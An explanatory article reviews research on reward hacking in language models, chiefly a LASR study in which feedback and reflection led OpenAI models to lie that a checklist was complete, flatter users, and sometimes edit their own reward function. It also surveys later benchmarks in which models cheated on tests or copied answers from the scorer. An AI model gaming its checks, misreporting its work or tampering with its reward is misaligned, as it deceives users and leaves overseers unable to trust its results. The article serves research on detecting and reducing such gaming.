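Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. A well-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent to score as many points as possible, and it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent never finished the race, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) used the race to illustrate that rewarding intermediate steps makes a task easier to learn but can change which strategy scores best.

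The boat agent knew nothing about races, so it couldn't know what its designers wanted, but language models often do. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model once copied the correct answer from the scoring system instead of writing the fast program it was asked for. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

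McKee-Reid and colleagues at LASR built on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues. Denison's team took models trained to be helpful, but not harmless or honest, and trained them further on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. Some of the models then edited their own reward function, the code that calculates their score. Denison's team suspected that a model might never discover such behaviour on its own. The LASR team tested this on four OpenAI models that had been trained to be honest: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview.

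### Five tasks and another try

The team adapted all five tasks from the earlier study.

| Task | What the model had to do | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | Answer a philosophical question from a user who has stated their views | Agreeing with the user |
| Tool-use flattery | Rate a user's deliberately bad poems from 1 to 5 | A rating of at least 3 |
| Nudged checklist | Check whether all preparations for an expensive experiment are complete, when some are not; a note warns that the user will double-check | Reporting that they are complete |
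| Insubordinate checklist | The same, with the checklist presented differently | Reporting that they are complete |
| Reward tampering | Find out how many rounds of training have taken place, which no file records | Changing the reward function so that it pays out a positive score |

The paper's opening summary describes the insubordinate checklist task as editing the checklist to deceive the user, but under the scoring rules a false report was enough to pass. The team recorded separately whether the model had also altered the checklist, which would have hidden the lie.

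In the standard condition, the model got one attempt. In the other condition, which the team called in-context reinforcement learning, it received its score after each attempt. If the score was too low, the model had to reflect on how to do better and try again, with all its earlier attempts and reflections still in its context. The run ended when an attempt succeeded or the attempts ran out. The model's weights did not change, so any change in behaviour came from the text in its context.

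### What reflection changed

On the insubordinate checklist task, gpt-4o-mini never gamed its score in more than 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. The highest rate with reflection among the other three models was 97%. In single attempts, gpt-4o gamed the task 0.2% of the time and o1-mini 1.1%. More capable models generally needed fewer reflections and gamed the task more often.

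A run with reflection contains several attempts, which alone would raise the success rate somewhat, but repetition explains little of the increase. Ten independent attempts at o1-mini's rate of 1.1% would include at least one success only about 10% of the time. For gpt-4o-mini, no successes in 10,240 attempts means the true rate is probably below 0.03%, which would give at most a 0.3% chance of success over ten attempts. The team observed far higher rates for both models.

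It is harder to tell whether reflection itself caused the change. On the checklist tasks, the model must finally record either "complete" or "incomplete". A low score for "incomplete" strongly suggests that "complete" would do better, and a model could act on this without reflecting. The team compared single attempts with a combination of scores, reflection and further attempts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A third condition, with scores and further attempts but no reflection, would have helped isolate the effect of reflection.

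The intention behind a false report is also sometimes unclear. In some transcripts the model planned to deceive the user. In others it tried to carry out the missing steps even though the task said it was too late, which looks more like confused helpfulness than deceit.

Reflection led gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini to game every task except reward tampering, where neither model ever changed its reward function. The team didn't report an equivalent test of the two o1 models. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can lead a model to tell a simple lie, but not that it can lead one to sabotage the scoring system.

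### Training on the successful attempts

The team then tested whether training a model on gaming found through reflection would make that gaming spread. They used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained further to imitate those that score above a threshold. McKee-Reid and colleagues did this with gpt-4o-mini on the first four tasks in turn, carrying the trained model from each task to the next. They used reward tampering only for testing.

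The team ran the whole sequence three times with single attempts and three times with up to five attempts and reflection. Both methods had the same limit on how much text the model could write for each task. They stopped a run when a task yielded fewer than ten successful examples. The table shows how many examples each run collected.

| Training task | Single attempts, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | With reflection, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
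|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 336 / 310 / 282 | 91 / 81 / 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 20 / 10 / 59 | 70 / 56 / 35 |
| Nudged checklist | stopped / stopped / 19 | 12 / 45 / 5 |
| Insubordinate checklist | stopped / stopped / 342 | 78 / 144 / stopped |

Reflection wasted text on the easy first task that could have gone into new attempts, but it helped more runs get past the nudged checklist. After training, the team tested the models with single attempts and no reflection. Models from two of the three runs with reflection edited their reward function in very rare cases, while no model from the single-attempt runs did.

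This is weak evidence that reflection makes tampering more likely. If two of the six runs were going to produce tampering regardless of method, both would fall in the reflection group one time in five by chance. The reflection group also completed more training, since two of its runs finished all four tasks and only one single-attempt run did. That single-attempt run collected 342 examples of lying about the checklist, more than either of the others, and still produced no tampering. Reflection may have contributed to tampering mostly by keeping the training going. McKee-Reid and colleagues wrote only that reflection "may increase" gaming, and warned that their experiments were too small to support conclusions about how companies train models.

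In all five tasks, gaming was also the only way to get a high score, so every example that passed the filter involved gaming. In ordinary training, most successful attempts would probably be honest. The team pointed out that Denison and colleagues had got similar results when they also rewarded helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, which makes this less of a problem for the training experiment. But the 97% is still a poor guide to how often a model would cheat when honest work can succeed.

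### Reward hacking in newer models

Newer models often don't need reflection to start gaming their scores. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models do it without any training on the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a design close to the LASR team's. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks but only 2.9% of a set of shorter problems altered in the same way.

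Differences between tests can therefore be larger than differences between models. METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its attempts on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the scoring code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, warns against combining such rates or using them to infer that larger models game their scores more. The same caution applies to the LASR team's finding about more capable models, which is based on four models from one company.

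When honest work can succeed, gaming is less common but doesn't disappear. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks that they could complete either properly or by a shortcut. The rate of gaming ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. The gaming in the LASR tasks may therefore be an extreme case of what models also do when an honest solution is possible but difficult.

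#### Feedback within a conversation

Later studies support the LASR team's broader claim that a model's first attempt can be a poor predictor of what it does after feedback, but the size of the effect varies widely. When Zhong and colleagues allowed repeated submissions with feedback, the average cheating rate on one set of tasks rose only from 33% to 38%. Their models already cheated often on the first try, which left less room for feedback to raise the rate.

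The closest parallel is *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row. The models had a memory of the earlier games, and the answer was hidden in a file. Three of the models often took several games to find and use the file, but after doing so once they almost always did it again. Two others never used it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that other agents' results can have a similar effect. About 7% of agents working alone on programming problems with a faulty test cheated to pass it, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Telling agents in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests also raised cheating, from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. This suggests that information about scoring can change a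 model's behaviour without any prompt to reflect, a possibility the LASR experiment left open. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the LASR paper in their work on what they call in-context reward hacking. When they gave models wrong test results for programs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both changed correct programs into incorrect ones. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong result made sense, which could be misplaced trust in the feedback rather than an attempt to cheat. Adding examples of wrong feedback to one small model's training cut the errors that the researchers classed as reward hacking from 855 to 85.

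#### The effect of training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) have since found better evidence that some kinds of training encourage gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%, and rose most on programming tasks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had been rewarded for gaming during training or had picked it up as a side effect of learning to reason.

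It is less clear that gaming spreads from minor cases to serious ones, as it seemed to in the LASR training runs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that gaming was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning, and that it spread across programming problems much more readily in OpenAI's open models than in the Qwen 3 family. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to game its tasks, sometimes in new ways, but did not become more broadly harmful. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained only gpt-4o-mini, so their result may not hold for other models.

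Newer, more capable models don't necessarily game their scores more. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked how models had passed SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Among tasks that each company's compared models had passed, the share with confirmed gaming rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions differed, so the models may not explain the whole change. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 had gamed 24 and Fable 5.1 only four, so the drop doesn't come only from comparing different tasks.

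Changing the task can also greatly reduce gaming. Thaman closed loopholes and cut gaming by 87.7% without making the models less successful at the tasks. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help when they found an error in a task, which reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9%. The LASR checklist tasks had no such option. A model that truthfully reported an incomplete checklist scored −1, and in the reflection condition it then had to think about how to score higher.
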